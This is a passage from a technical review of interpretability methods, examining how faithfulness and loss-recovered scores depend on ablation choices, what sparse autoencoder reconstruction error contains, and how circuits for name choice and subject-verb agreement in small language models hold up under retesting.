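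Even the order of the arithmetic affected the score. The original researchers averaged the margins over all prompts and then took a ratio. Taking a ratio for each prompt and then averaging the ratios gave much higher scores. An example with two invented prompts shows why.

| | Model's margin | Circuit's margin | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 4.0 | 3.0 | 75% |
| Second prompt | 0.5 | 1.0 | 200% |
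| Average | 2.25 | 2.0 | 89% from averaged margins, 138% from averaged ratios |

When the model barely prefers one name, the percentage has a tiny denominator, which probably explains some of the extreme values that Miller and colleagues found, in the tens of thousands of per cent. Even the middle half of the prompts had values spanning up to 50 percentage points. The circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

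A score above 100% means that the ablated parts had been reducing the margin, so the circuit is still missing something that affects the answer. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a ratio of 3.48 for one circuit in Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and 0.07 for another in a Gemma model. Including more features in the Gemma circuits slowly brought the ratio closer to 1, though not steadily.

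Some of this sensitivity is legitimate, because different ablations test different claims. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which calculates what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One connection supplies only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. The connection belongs in the circuit if ablating it means setting it to zero, because that destroys the position information, but not if it means substituting the connection's value on another input, because that changes nothing. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation to define the correct circuit and to search for it, all three automatic search methods they tested found it perfectly.

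In the Mary and John task, zero ablation tests an explanation of why the model produces a name at all, whereas mean ablation over similar sentences tests an explanation of which name it produces. A circuit could fully explain the choice of name but leave much of why the model produces a name unexplained. Researchers can justify their choice of ablation by the question they are asking, but they can't justify the number of prompts or the order of averaging that way, because changing those doesn't change the question. If a score depends heavily on those two choices, it is unreliable whatever the claim.

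MIB deals with part of the problem by fixing the paired prompts for everyone, so that different methods for finding circuits face the same test. Mueller and colleagues also split faithfulness into two scores. They measure it for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. If f(k) is the faithfulness of a circuit containing a share k of the connections, the scores are

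performance ratio = ∫ f(k) dk

distance from the model = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. If faithfulness were 1.4 over half the range and 0.6 over the other half, the performance ratio would be a seemingly ideal 1.0, but the distance would be 0.4. The first score suits a search for parts that help the model give the right answer. The second suits an explanation of everything the model does on the task, including parts that work against that answer.

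Standard tests make scores comparable, but the scores still depend on choices built into the tests. Mueller and colleagues accept that both the paired prompt and the metric help define the task. Karvonen and colleagues keep zero ablation in SAEBench, but treat the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction quality as a necessary but not sufficient test of an SAE. Loss recovered is one of the benchmark's eight measures.

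### What to report beside the percentage

A paper that reports a loss-recovered percentage should at least give the three losses behind it, in nats, and state which part was ablated, what values replaced it and what text was used. Readers can then calculate the score for a different baseline. A revised version of the gated SAE paper includes the raw losses for this reason. A paper on circuits should likewise give the raw margins, their spread across prompts and how they were averaged.

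To support the claim that a mechanism operates, researchers need to compare the hypothesis's score with that of a control that leaves the mechanism out. In one parenthesis experiment, Redwood Research claimed that two later heads get their count of parentheses from a particular head in the first layer. The hypothesis recovered 88% of the loss. When the researchers gave that first-layer head a random input, the score was still 84%. The evidence for the head's role is therefore the four-point difference.

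A claim about what a single component does needs a baseline that ablates only that component. If the baseline ablates more, the rest of the model can account for most of the score. The claim also needs a measure that doesn't let errors on different inputs cancel out.

If researchers claim to understand a whole model, the most useful comparison is with simpler predictors on the same text, including a constant guess, an n-gram model and a smaller model from the same family.

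## What sparse autoencoder reconstruction error contains

The meaning of a low score depends on what the explanation leaves out. Researchers lose no understanding by ignoring an SAE's reconstruction error if it contains only noise from the activations, but whole mechanisms may go unexplained if the SAE misses variables that the model computes and later uses.

The error can also come from the SAE adding something that wasn't in the activation. If an activation contains 3 units of "French text" and the SAE returns 3 units of that plus 1 unit of "legal document", the error is −1 unit of "legal document". Removing this error from a circuit will probably make the predictions worse, even though the model never computed anything about legal documents.

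### Two meanings of "dark matter"

Chris Olah used the term "dark matter" for features that a network may contain in great numbers but that are too rare for SAEs to find. He did so in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), notes that the team asked readers to treat as preliminary results. Engels and colleagues use the same term for unexplained variance, which is a different quantity.

Suppose a model has a million rare features, each active on one token in a million, so that on average one of them is active at any token. If an SAE correctly reconstructs 60 other features of the same size at each token but misses all the rare ones, it leaves only about 1/61, or 1.6%, of the activation's squared length unexplained. Olah's dark matter could therefore include a huge number of features even when the unexplained variance is small. A large unexplained variance, on the other hand, might contain no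 features.

Shi and colleagues point out that researchers have also used the name for the share of influence that passes through error nodes in a circuit diagram, and for the share of prompts for which a diagram gives no satisfying explanation. These numbers can't be converted into one another.

### The error that extra latents leave behind

One way to investigate the error is to see whether it disappears as SAEs get larger. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs of many sizes on GPT-2 Small and on models in the GPT-4 family. A simple power law, in which each doubling of the number of latents removes the same fraction of the error, didn't fit well. They got a substantially better fit by adding a constant:

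error = a · n^(−b) + e

Here n is the number of latents, and e is the error (the fraction of variance unexplained) that would remain no matter how large n became.

For GPT-4, the constant depends on k, the number of latents that the SAE may use at each token:

e = exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

This gives about 0.20 when k is 32 and 0.18 when k is 128. The full formula gives an error of about 0.30 for an SAE with 16 million latents and 32 active at a time, so the constant accounts for two-thirds of that error.

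Gao and colleagues hadn't expected a constant. To explain it, they suggested that activations might contain unstructured noise, which an SAE can hardly compress. As a control, they trained SAEs on random Gaussian vectors with the same number of dimensions. Shi and colleagues report that the error on these vectors scaled as the number of latents to the power of about −0.04, compared with −0.26 for GPT-2 Small's activations. At those rates, using ten times as many latents would remove 45% of the error on the activations but only 9% on the random vectors.

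A mixture of learnable features and noise would therefore produce roughly the curve that Gao and colleagues observed. But any other component that SAEs learn very slowly would too, including one that the model uses, so the control doesn't establish that noise is the right explanation.

The constant isn't a true minimum either. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active latent, by having a separate latent for every possible direction. Such an SAE would explain nothing, but its possibility means the curve must eventually fall below the constant. Shi and colleagues note more generally that extrapolating a constant from the tested sizes doesn't prove a limit for every method of finding features.

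### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels and colleagues looked for structure in the error. They used published SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 2B and 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens and discarded the first 200 positions of each, where SAEs do unusually well. They fit linear regressions on 150,000 of the remaining activations, which numbered about 247,000, and tested them on the rest.

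One regression predicts the whole error vector from the activation x, and another predicts the error's squared length:

error ≈ Bx + c

‖error‖² ≈ a · x + d

They scored each by R², the share of variance the prediction explains. R² for the error vector ranged from 0.15 to 0.72 across SAEs, and was lower for SAEs with more latents or more active latents per token. They report 0.70 to 0.95 for the squared length, but also much weaker predictions in the first and last few layers. Outside the earliest layers, simpler predictors such as the token's identity, the activation's length and the model's loss did considerably worse.

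The first result, the error vector's high linear predictability, shows that the SAE consistently misses some directions, but not what those directions contain. A linear regression on the activation can predict the error even if the missing component is pure noise. If one coordinate of the activation is a random number and the SAE ignores it, the error in that coordinate equals the random number, so the regression predicts it perfectly.

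The squared length of the error is more informative. For noise that is equally likely to be positive or negative, the squared length has no linear relationship with the activation, because 2 and −2 have the same square. Missing features can produce one. Suppose an SAE omits two features at right angles to each other, one with a value of 3 whenever it is present and the other with a value of 2. The squared length of the error is 9 if only the first is present, 4 if only the second is, and 13 if both are. A linear readout gives these numbers by multiplying the first feature's value by 3 and the second's by 2, then adding the results.

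The high scores for squared length are therefore evidence that the error contains more than simple Gaussian noise. They don't rule out noise whose size varies with the context, since a regression could predict which contexts have larger noise.

Engels and colleagues also found that multiplying a smaller SAE's error at each token by a single constant predicts a large SAE's error at that token quite well. Larger SAEs have less error overall, but they tend to be worst on the same tokens as smaller ones.

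Engels and colleagues say that about half of the error vector is linearly predictable. Shi and colleagues caution that the R² behind this figure is an average over coordinates, which weights every coordinate equally however much it varies. Suppose the error has two coordinates, with variances of 9 and 1, and the regression explains 10% of the first and 90% of the second. The average R² is 50%, but the regression explains only 1.8 of the 10 units of total variance, or 18%. In other cases, the true share could be higher than the average. "About half" is therefore a reasonable summary of the statistic that Engels and colleagues calculated, but it doesn't establish how much of the error's variance is linearly predictable.

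### Absent features, linear error and nonlinear error

Engels and colleagues used the regression to divide the error:

error = linear error + nonlinear error

The linear error is what the regression predicts, and the nonlinear error is the rest. In the middle layers, as the SAEs grew with the number of active latents held fixed, the linear error shrank while the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant. The same pattern held at individual tokens. In other layers the nonlinear error fell slightly, though fewer SAEs were available there.

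For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 active latents, Shi and colleagues give the fitted fraction of variance unexplained as

0.186 + 2.708 · W^(−0.317)

where W is the number of latents. Engels and colleagues attribute the shrinking term to absent features, which an SAE would learn if it had more latents.

| Number of latents | Total unexplained | Attributed to absent features | Absent features as a share of the total |
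|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.311 | 0.125 | 40% |
| 131,072 | 0.251 | 0.065 | 26% |
| 1,048,576 | 0.219 | 0.033 | 15% |
| About 1 billion (extrapolated) | 0.190 | 0.004 | 2% |

The constant is close to the 0.189 that Gao and colleagues' formula gives for 60 active latents in GPT-4. This may be a coincidence, because the models differ and Gao and colleagues rescaled the activations before training.

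The constant includes both nonlinear error and some linear error that more latents wouldn't remove. In an SAE with 16,384 latents, the nonlinear and linear errors were about equal, so each was roughly 0.155. If the nonlinear error stayed at 0.155 as the SAE grew, the linear error would level off at about 0.03. By this rough calculation, nonlinear error would make up around 70% of a million-latent SAE's error.

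### Are the two parts really different?

A regression splits any vector into a predicted part and a remainder, so the split might not be meaningful. Engels and colleagues tested in three ways whether it is.

They repeated the prediction of squared length separately for the linear and nonlinear error, across 329 SAEs. The length was notably harder to predict for the nonlinear error, which suggests that this error contains fewer missing features. They also trained a new SAE on each kind of error. The one trained on linear error left 54% of the variance unexplained, and the one trained on nonlinear error left 59%. Another language model then wrote a description of each new latent and used it to predict where the latent would be active. These predictions were about five percentage points better for latents from the linear error.

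These differences are all in the same direction, but those between the new SAEs are small. An SAE trained on the supposedly featureless part still explained 41% of it, and its latents were only slightly harder to describe. Both results are hard to reconcile with a clean separation between features and everything else.

In the remaining test, they replaced activations in the model with the SAE's reconstruction plus one part of the error, and measured how much of the lost performance returned. Each part helped roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear error may have helped slightly more. The nonlinear error therefore matters for prediction, but this doesn't show that the model computes with it. Adding the error back also improves predictions in the example of French text and legal documents, because it cancels a concept that is in the SAE's reconstruction but not in the original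 activation.

Engels and colleagues think the SAE itself introduces much of the nonlinear error. In their model, reconstruction error has three sources: features the SAE hasn't learned, a dense component that no small set of directions can capture, and inaccuracies the SAE introduces in the features it has learned. They expect the regression to pick up mainly the first two, because the inaccuracies aren't a linear function of the SAE's input.

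They checked this with artificial data for which they knew the answer. They treated an SAE's reconstructions as real activations and deleted some latents to imitate absent features. They added noise either to the activations, to imitate the dense component, or to the SAE's output, to imitate introduced error. The regression's estimate of the dense component correlated at 0.98 with the noise added to the activations, and its estimate of introduced error correlated at 0.90 with the noise added to the output.

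The method failed, however, when they built the artificial activations from random directions instead of the SAE's own. Even without added noise, removing features changed the estimates, which should have stayed the same. Their interpretation of the nonlinear error is therefore plausible only if real activations are arranged much like the SAE's latents, and because of the error, we can't be sure that they are.

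### Attempts to shrink the nonlinear error

If the SAE introduces the nonlinear error, a better SAE should have less of it. An SAE selects its active latents in one quick calculation, which can easily produce a poor combination. Engels and colleagues replaced this step with gradient pursuit, a slower algorithm that searches for a better combination of the same number of latents. The total unexplained variance fell by 3–5%, but the nonlinear error hardly changed. Poor selection of latents therefore isn't the main cause of the nonlinear error, but the dictionary or the limit on active latents could still be.

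Using SAEs for the parts that add up to layer 20's residual stream was somewhat more successful. These parts are the stream at layer 19 and the outputs of an attention layer and an MLP. Their SAE reconstructions predicted 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error and 6% to 10% of the total error. This may be useful in circuit diagrams, but it leaves most of the error unexplained.

The reconstruction at layer 20 predicted 50% of the nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues warn against reading much into this number, because they calculate the nonlinear error by subtracting that same reconstruction.

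### Do SAE errors do unusual damage?

In 2024, Wes Gurnee compared SAE errors with random ones by replacing GPT-2 Small's residual stream at one layer with either an SAE's reconstruction or a randomly chosen point at the same distance from the original activation. Over 2 million tokens, the reconstruction changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random point did, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, and raised the loss two to four times as much. He ruled out shrinkage as the cause. The gap persisted when he replaced the activation at only one token, so errors accumulating over a passage don't fully explain it. SAEs for attention outputs showed a much smaller gap, with ratios of 0.9 to 1.7.

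Gurnee called the errors "pathological" because they were systematically worse than random errors of the same length. But a random error changes the predictions unusually little for its length. Suppose activations have 800 dimensions and the model's predictions depend on only 100 of them. On average, a random error has only an eighth of its squared length in those 100 dimensions. For small errors, the divergence between the original and altered predictions grows roughly with the square of the error, so an error of the same length that lies entirely within those dimensions would cause about eight times as much divergence.

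In a fairer follow-up comparison, Stefan Heimersheim, Jake Mendel and Daniel Lee moved the activation in the direction of the difference between two randomly chosen activations. Engels and colleagues report that SAE errors were no longer unusually harmful by this standard. The errors affect predictions about as much as real differences between activations do. This removes the main reason to call them pathological, but it also counts against the idea that they are harmless noise spread evenly in all directions.

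Some of what SAEs leave out may be unnecessary. *ScopeSAE* (2026) presents an SAE built around directions that are relevant to prediction. In some settings, the model's loss was lower with the reconstruction than with the original activation. *ScopeSAE* proposes that this happens because the SAE removes a component that is at right angles to those directions and irrelevant to prediction. Adding back the prediction-relevant part of the error still lowered the loss by 0.111. Other SAEs in the comparison didn't improve on the original activations, so the result may not hold for SAE errors in general.

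The size of an error is also a poor guide to its importance. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which Gurnee and others isolated a small part of each concept's representation, chosen because the model's output was especially sensitive to it. This part typically contained 6–7% of the variance. When they swapped it for the corresponding part of a second concept, that concept appeared among the model's top five outputs on 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped everything else. A reconstruction could therefore explain over 90% of the variance and still lose most of what affects the model's answer, though the experiment didn't test whether SAEs lose this part. The models are proprietary, and Shi and colleagues found no replication.

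Shi and colleagues cite an opposite case, in which the direction with the most variance had no effect on the model after the first token position, yet an ordinary SAE used 593 latents to represent it.

*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) tests whether the effects of individual latents can predict the effect of changing several together, using six SAEs at the same place in Gemma 3 1B. The fraction of variance unexplained had almost no correlation with errors in predicting the direction of the combined effect (between −0.01 and −0.11 across three behaviours). A measure of how far the separate effects were from adding up to the combined effect correlated more strongly with these errors (0.27 to 0.43).

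Reconstruction error can also vary between inputs in ways that an average doesn't show. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that inputs unlike the training data need more latents to describe and often have larger reconstruction errors. This may help explain why Google DeepMind's probes for harmful intent lost more accuracy on unfamiliar prompts when they used only an SAE's reconstruction.

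### A circuit that needs its errors

The clearest evidence that SAE errors contain something specific comes from a circuit for subject–verb agreement. Given "The girls that the assistants hate", a model should continue with a plural verb such as "go". The verb must agree with "girls", regardless of the nouns and verbs in between. Samuel Marks and colleagues built a circuit for this task in Gemma 2 2B from SAE latents and error nodes. Removing the residual-stream error nodes destroyed the circuit's performance, while removing those for attention and MLP outputs did much less damage.

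A team at AI Safety Camp, a programme for research on AI risk, tried to find out why. They noticed that the most influential error nodes came just before a latent in layer 18 that represents a plural subject. After that layer, the error nodes had little influence on other latents. The team guessed that the errors carried intermediate steps in computing this latent. If so, setting the latent to its normal value should repair the circuit even with the errors removed.

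They kept only 16,433 of their 50,538 sentences, because small margins between the right and wrong verbs had produced extreme faithfulness scores. Dropping the other sentences lowered the average faithfulness of one circuit of about 1,000 nodes from 0.83 to 0.53. They then replaced the error nodes at the last token with their average values in every layer except the final two, and restored selected latents to their values in the intact model.

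| Latents restored | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| None | 0.13 |
| The plural-subject latent in layer 18 | No improvement |
| The 25 most influential in layer 18 | About 0.6 |
| The 25 most influential in each of layers 18 and 19 | Roughly 0.75 to 0.9 |
| The 3 most influential in each of layers 16 to 21 | About 1 |

Restoring one latent did nothing, so the original guess was wrong. But restoring a small group of later latents undid nearly all the damage. This didn't work for the last layer's error node, which remained important no matter what the team restored.

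The errors are still needed, because the restored values came from a run of the model in which the errors were present. Restoring those values gives later layers the result of a calculation that the damaged circuit could no longer do. The experiment shows where the errors have their effect, but not what they contain.

The plural-subject latents may well be real, and they appear to carry information that the model uses. But a circuit diagram that omits the reconstruction errors can't explain how the model computes those latents.

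### Unfinished features or a damaged model?

The team's preferred explanation is cross-layer superposition, an idea from Anthropic. A model may build a feature over several layers, each adding part of it to the residual stream. An SAE trained on a single layer might capture the finished feature but not the unfinished one, which would end up in the error. This would explain why the errors matter up to about layer 18 but matter little after that.

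Anthropic has found latents that are active across many layers. Shi and colleagues note that this is consistent with the idea that models compute some features over several layers, but doesn't prove it, because a model could also complete a feature in one layer and then amplify it in the next. Shi and colleagues tried to test the idea with crosscoders, which are similar to SAEs but learn a shared dictionary for several layers. The training didn't work well and left many latents that were never active.

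A more mundane possibility is that each SAE missed some ordinary features. The team found this odd, because about a dozen successive SAEs would all have had to miss the same features, and agreement is a very common task. Still, SAEs for neighbouring layers are trained on similar activations with the same method, so they could plausibly miss the same features.

A researcher commenting on the work offered a more mundane explanation, based on the division into linear and nonlinear error. The errors may contain no useful information and only keep the activations in their normal range. Removing them would then give later layers an input unlike any the model produces, so those layers couldn't compute the plural-subject latents properly.

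The main evidence against this comes from swapping an error node's value between a sentence with a singular subject and one with a plural subject. The swap makes the model favour the other form of the verb. An error that only kept activations in their normal range shouldn't carry information about whether the subject is plural. The commenter agreed that this weakens the objection considerably, though both explanations could be partly right.

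The obvious next experiment is to remove the linear and nonlinear errors separately and see which one the circuit needs. If it needs the linear error, the errors probably contain features or unfinished pieces of features. If it needs only the nonlinear error, damage from an imperfect reconstruction becomes a much more likely explanation.

The team also trained classifiers to detect simple facts about a sentence from the errors, such as whether it contained "not" or was true. The classifiers were more accurate on the full activations than on the errors, although an earlier, weaker training method had suggested the opposite. The errors do contain information that classifiers can extract, but the team found no good evidence that any particular kind of information is concentrated there.

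### Comparing the possible sources

Researchers have proposed several sources for the error, and they have very different implications for coverage.

| Possible source | Is the model's own computation missing? | Would more latents help? |
|---|---|---|
| Rare features | Yes | Yes, but slowly |
| Dense structure | Perhaps, or it may be noise | Very little |
| Curved structure | Yes | Yes, with many latents for one concept |
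| Features spread across layers | Yes | Unclear |
| Shrinkage | No, only its strength is wrong | No |
| Dead latents | Yes, if the SAE needed them | Only if the new latents stay active |
| Inaccuracies the SAE introduces | No | Apparently not much |

Shrinkage probably accounts for little of the error in recent SAEs. Engels and colleagues found that the reconstructions of Gemma's activations were about 10% shorter than the originals. If that were the only fault, the error would be 10% of the activation's length, and so only 1% of its squared length. Shrinkage may not even have caused the shortfall, because an SAE that perfectly reconstructed 81% of the squared length and omitted the rest would also produce vectors 10% too short (0.9² is 0.81). Engels and colleagues also tested whether their linear error was just shrinkage. If it were, the error would point in the same direction as the activation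 and the cosine of the angle between them would be 1, but they measured a cosine of about 0.5.

Dead latents, which have stopped activating, reduce an SAE's effective size. In an earlier Anthropic SAE with 34 million latents, only 12 million were alive. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die without countermeasures, but cut this to 7% in their 16-million-latent SAE. The fitted curve for Gemma suggests that if only 12 in every 34 latents of a million-latent SAE were alive, the unexplained fraction would rise modestly, from about 0.22 to 0.23.

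Curved structure's contribution to reconstruction error is harder to assess. A model may represent a quantity such as the day of the week as a position on a circle, which no single direction can capture. Researchers have found such circles, and a curved representation of how many characters a line contains. If an SAE could use only one latent at a time for a circle, eight evenly spaced latents would leave about 5% of the circle's variance unexplained, and sixteen would leave 1.3%. As Shi and colleagues observe, curvature alone doesn't imply a lower limit on the error, because adding latents keeps improving the approximation.

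Rare features are the best-supported source of the part of the error that shrinks as SAEs grow. Shi and colleagues point to tests on synthetic data in which SAEs recovered few features, almost all of them among the most frequent. Rare features may still be harder to recover than the falling error suggests. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* proves that when a component lies along a single direction, infinitely many SAEs can reconstruct it perfectly, so reconstruction can improve without establishing which latents are correct.

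The main candidates for the part of the error that doesn't shrink are dense structure and inaccuracies introduced by the SAE. In Gemma, a million-latent SAE leaves 22% of the variance unexplained. If most of that is introduced error, the latents may cover more of the model's computation than the score suggests. If most of it is dense structure that later layers use, a large part of the computation isn't made of sparse features, and no SAE of practical size will reveal it. The agreement circuit strongly suggests that the error isn't only noise. But that circuit handles one grammatical task in one small model, and nobody has yet shown how much of the error elsewhere carries information that the model needs.

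## Whether coverage tracks correctness

An explanation's coverage score is an imperfect guide to whether the explanation is correct. The induction account's low initial score did expose a mistake. But researchers have also found explanations that score well and still miss part of the mechanism, and a component that makes up little of a model's activity but has a large effect on its answers.

### A circuit for choosing between two names

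Several teams have retested the circuit for the Mary and John task, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) call indirect object identification in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Each sentence introduces two names, repeats one as the giver and stops just before the recipient: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". GPT-2 Small scores the right name higher than the other on 99.3% of these sentences, and the average margin across all of them is 3.56.

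Wang and colleagues claimed that the model finds the names in the sentence, rules out the one that appears twice and outputs the one that remains. In their circuit, 26 attention heads in seven groups carry out these steps.

| Group | Heads | What the heads do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal a repeat |
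| Induction | 4 | Signal the same repeat, using the previous-token heads' record |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 4 | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its score |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Raise the score of "Mary" when researchers remove the name movers |

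One of the negative name movers is L10H7, which McDougall and colleagues later explained as copy suppression.

The evidence for these roles doesn't depend on a coverage score. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, changing one connection at a time. To test the S-inhibition heads, they replaced only the signals from those heads to the name movers with values from a sentence containing three unrelated names. The name movers then paid more attention to the first "John" and less to "Mary", as the account predicts.

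### The completeness criterion

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the margin fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. They could not have discovered this by measuring faithfulness. Suppose a model runs two identical circuits in parallel and answers correctly if either one succeeds. If researchers find the first circuit and ablate everything else, that circuit will reproduce the model's answers perfectly, even though it is only half of what the model uses.

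They therefore proposed a completeness criterion. Researchers remove the same set of parts, K, from both the circuit and the full model, then compare the results:

incompleteness = |F(circuit without K) − F(model without K)|

Here F is the average margin between the two names, and the difference should be small for every K within the circuit. Suppose each of the two parallel circuits gives a margin of 3 by itself. If K is the whole first circuit, removing it leaves the explanation with a margin of 0, while the model still has a margin of 3 from its second circuit. The incompleteness is 3, so the test detects that the explanation omits the second circuit.

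A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test them all. Random subsets and whole groups of heads gave small differences. But the circuit failed the hardest test, in which a search built up the worst subset one head at a time and found differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original margin.

The criterion can still separate better accounts from worse ones. Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a cruder one that left out the backup and negative name movers. The cruder circuit was at least as faithful, since its margin differed from the model's by 0.1, while the full circuit's differed by 0.46. But tests on random subsets and whole groups were enough to show that the cruder circuit was incomplete. The two circuits did about equally badly only under the step-by-step search.

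How much a failure of completeness matters is debatable. A head that does nothing until researchers damage the model isn't part of how the intact model chooses a name, whereas in the example of two parallel circuits, the omitted circuit is always working. Leaving out either one counts against completeness, and the criterion doesn't distinguish between the two omissions.

### Whether a circuit makes the model's mistakes

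A circuit that captures how a model chooses a name should also reproduce the model's wrong choices. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100,000 sentences, of which GPT-2 Small got 884 wrong. A circuit that always gave the right name would agree with the model 99.1% of the time but reproduce none of its mistakes.

The circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand comes close to always giving the correct name. Under mean ablation, its faithfulness is 0.956. It agrees with the model on 99.5% of the sentences the model gets right, but on only 15.2% of those the model gets wrong, and it gives the correct name on the rest.

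Circuits found by three automated methods reproduced between 11.4% and 41.7% of the model's errors. The circuit that reproduced the fewest had a faithfulness of 1.486, meaning it favoured the right name more strongly than the model does. All three methods optimise for matching the model's output probabilities, so their objective doesn't reward correct answers as such. But errors made up only about 1% of the examples used to find the circuits.

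When Zhang and colleagues gave errors half the weight in one method's objective, error reproduction rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. The rarity of errors doesn't fully explain why circuits miss them. Gemma 2 2B was wrong on 38% of the hard science questions used to find one circuit. With 1% of its connections, that circuit matched 80.3% of the model's correct choices but only 54.4% of its wrong ones.

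Another task allows a more direct comparison of faithfulness and agreement. A small four-layer model must name the next argument in a piece of Python documentation, and it is wrong on 35% of prompts. The last column below averages the two kinds of agreement, weighted by how often the model is right and wrong.

| Circuit, under mean ablation | Faithfulness | Agreement where the model is right | Agreement where it is wrong | Agreement overall |
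|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, 8 heads | 1.017 | 77.1% | 35.8% | 62.5% |
| Automated, 52 connections | 0.990 | 74.8% | 37.2% | 61.5% |
| Automated, 129 connections | 0.729 | 67.7% | 53.3% | 62.6% |
| Automated, 500 connections | 0.651 | 65.6% | 69.4% | 66.9% |

Less faithful circuits reproduced more of the model's errors, and the least faithful circuit agreed with the model most often overall. This can happen because faithfulness here measures the average margin in favour of the correct answer, so a circuit can raise its score by being right where the model is wrong. But the study compared only four circuits, which differ in size, and the pattern disappears under its other two kinds of ablation. The results show that faithfulness can rank circuits badly, but they don't establish that it usually does.

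### Are the errors just close calls?

The model's mistakes might be hard for a circuit to reproduce simply because the two names have nearly equal scores in those cases. If the model scores the wrong name 0.2 above the right one, a circuit that is off by 0.3 can reverse the choice. The same error doesn't change the choice if the model scores the right name 4 higher.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether small margins explain the gap by pairing each error with a correct answer that had nearly the same margin. In the names task, they could pair 805 of the 884 errors. On these pairs, the manual circuit matched 94.9% of the correct answers and 14.8% of the errors, so small margins explain almost none of its gap. They explain more for one of the automated circuits under resample ablation, where pairing reduced the gap from 46 percentage points to 22.

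The science questions gave more mixed results. On the harder questions, a circuit with 2% of the connections in Llama 3.1 8B matched 80.0% of the model's correct answers. It matched only 46.7% of the correct answers whose margins were similar to those of the errors, and 54.9% of the errors, so this circuit matched the model poorly on close calls whether the model was right or wrong. For Gemma on the easier questions, gaps of 15 to 21 points remained at several circuit sizes.

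A gap can also shrink because the circuit matches the model less well. Switching from mean to resample ablation cut the manual documentation circuit's gap from 41 points to 8, mainly because the circuit stopped reproducing the model's correct answers. Researchers therefore need to report both kinds of agreement as well as the gap between them.

### What the manual circuit left out

Zhang and colleagues then searched for parts of GPT-2 Small that would restore the missing errors. They selected 63 of 3,574 possible additions, each an attention head at a particular position in the sentence. On 26,000 new sentences, the original circuit reproduced 32 of the model's 225 errors (14.2%), and the extended circuit reproduced 169 (75.1%). Agreement on correct answers fell by 0.41 percentage points, from 99.34% to 98.93%. On another new set of 5,200 sentences, it fell by 0.85 points, more than the 0.5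 points they had allowed.

An extended circuit might do better only because it keeps more of the network, or because the added parts push every answer towards the repeated name. Random extensions with a similar structure reproduced between 17% and 41% of the errors, with a median of 29%, so some of the improvement comes from keeping more heads, but most of it depends on which heads are kept. A constant push towards the repeated name, adjusted to lose as many correct answers as the extension did, reproduced only 20% of the errors.

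They also traced why the extension makes these errors. Given "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", the model answers "Courtney". Information about the object ("bone") changes the input to the S-inhibition heads, so the name movers pay more attention to the repeated name. When they gave the original circuit's name movers this altered signal, the circuit made 120 of the 137 newly recovered errors.

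They then replaced the information from the object with information from "snack", which corrected 107 of the 137. When they held the S-inhibition heads' output fixed during the replacement, 68 of those corrections disappeared. Much of the object's influence therefore passes through the S-inhibition heads, though the experiment doesn't show which property of a bone matters.

A smaller effect begins in the first layer, where five heads alter the representation of the correct name. This makes the name movers retrieve that name less strongly and the negative name movers retrieve it more strongly. Changing only this representation reproduced 35 of the 137 errors.

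The S-inhibition heads and name movers work much as Wang and colleagues originally claimed, and they produce the wrong answer when their inputs change. But the original account describes an algorithm that uses only names, while the model's choice also depends on other words. The faithfulness score of 0.956 did not reveal that these inputs were missing.

Reproducing a model's errors doesn't prove that an explanation is correct either. In an experiment on Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Zhang and colleagues added a fixed correction to the circuit's score for each answer letter. Error reproduction rose from 38.5% to 62.8%, and agreement on correct answers also improved, although the correction doesn't explain how the model computes its answers.

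### When a worse circuit gets a better score

Researchers often use faithfulness to choose between circuits. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether this picks the better of two circuits of equal size. They measured faithfulness on one set of prompts by how close each circuit's output probabilities were to the model's. On new prompts, they measured how often each circuit gave an acceptable answer, which on nearly every task meant the same answer as the model. They called it misranking when the more faithful circuit did worse on the new prompts.

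The most informative cases come from InterpBench, a collection of small models built to contain known mechanisms. Geng and colleagues took ten of these models and made rivals to each known mechanism by swapping some of its parts for others. When they calculated faithfulness with resample ablation, a rival ranked above the known mechanism in at most 9.3% of comparisons in each model. The rivals that wrongly ranked higher were worse by less than half a percentage point on average.

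Zero ablation gave much worse results for some models. In one, faithfulness misranked 72% of comparisons, and the circuit with the higher faithfulness agreed with the model 61 percentage points less often on average. The known mechanism agreed with the model 99.9% of the time, yet badly damaged circuits scored higher on faithfulness.

For language models, there is no known correct answer to compare circuits with. Geng and colleagues collected circuits from four automated methods on four tasks, including the names task, and compared pairs of circuits from the same method. Under resample ablation, the more faithful circuit was the worse one in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. The totals include ties, so the more faithful circuit was better in at most 86.8% of pairs for the best method and 75.6% for the worst. A higher faithfulness score therefore doesn't settle which of two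 circuits is better, although choosing the wrong one lost only about one or two percentage points on average in these comparisons.

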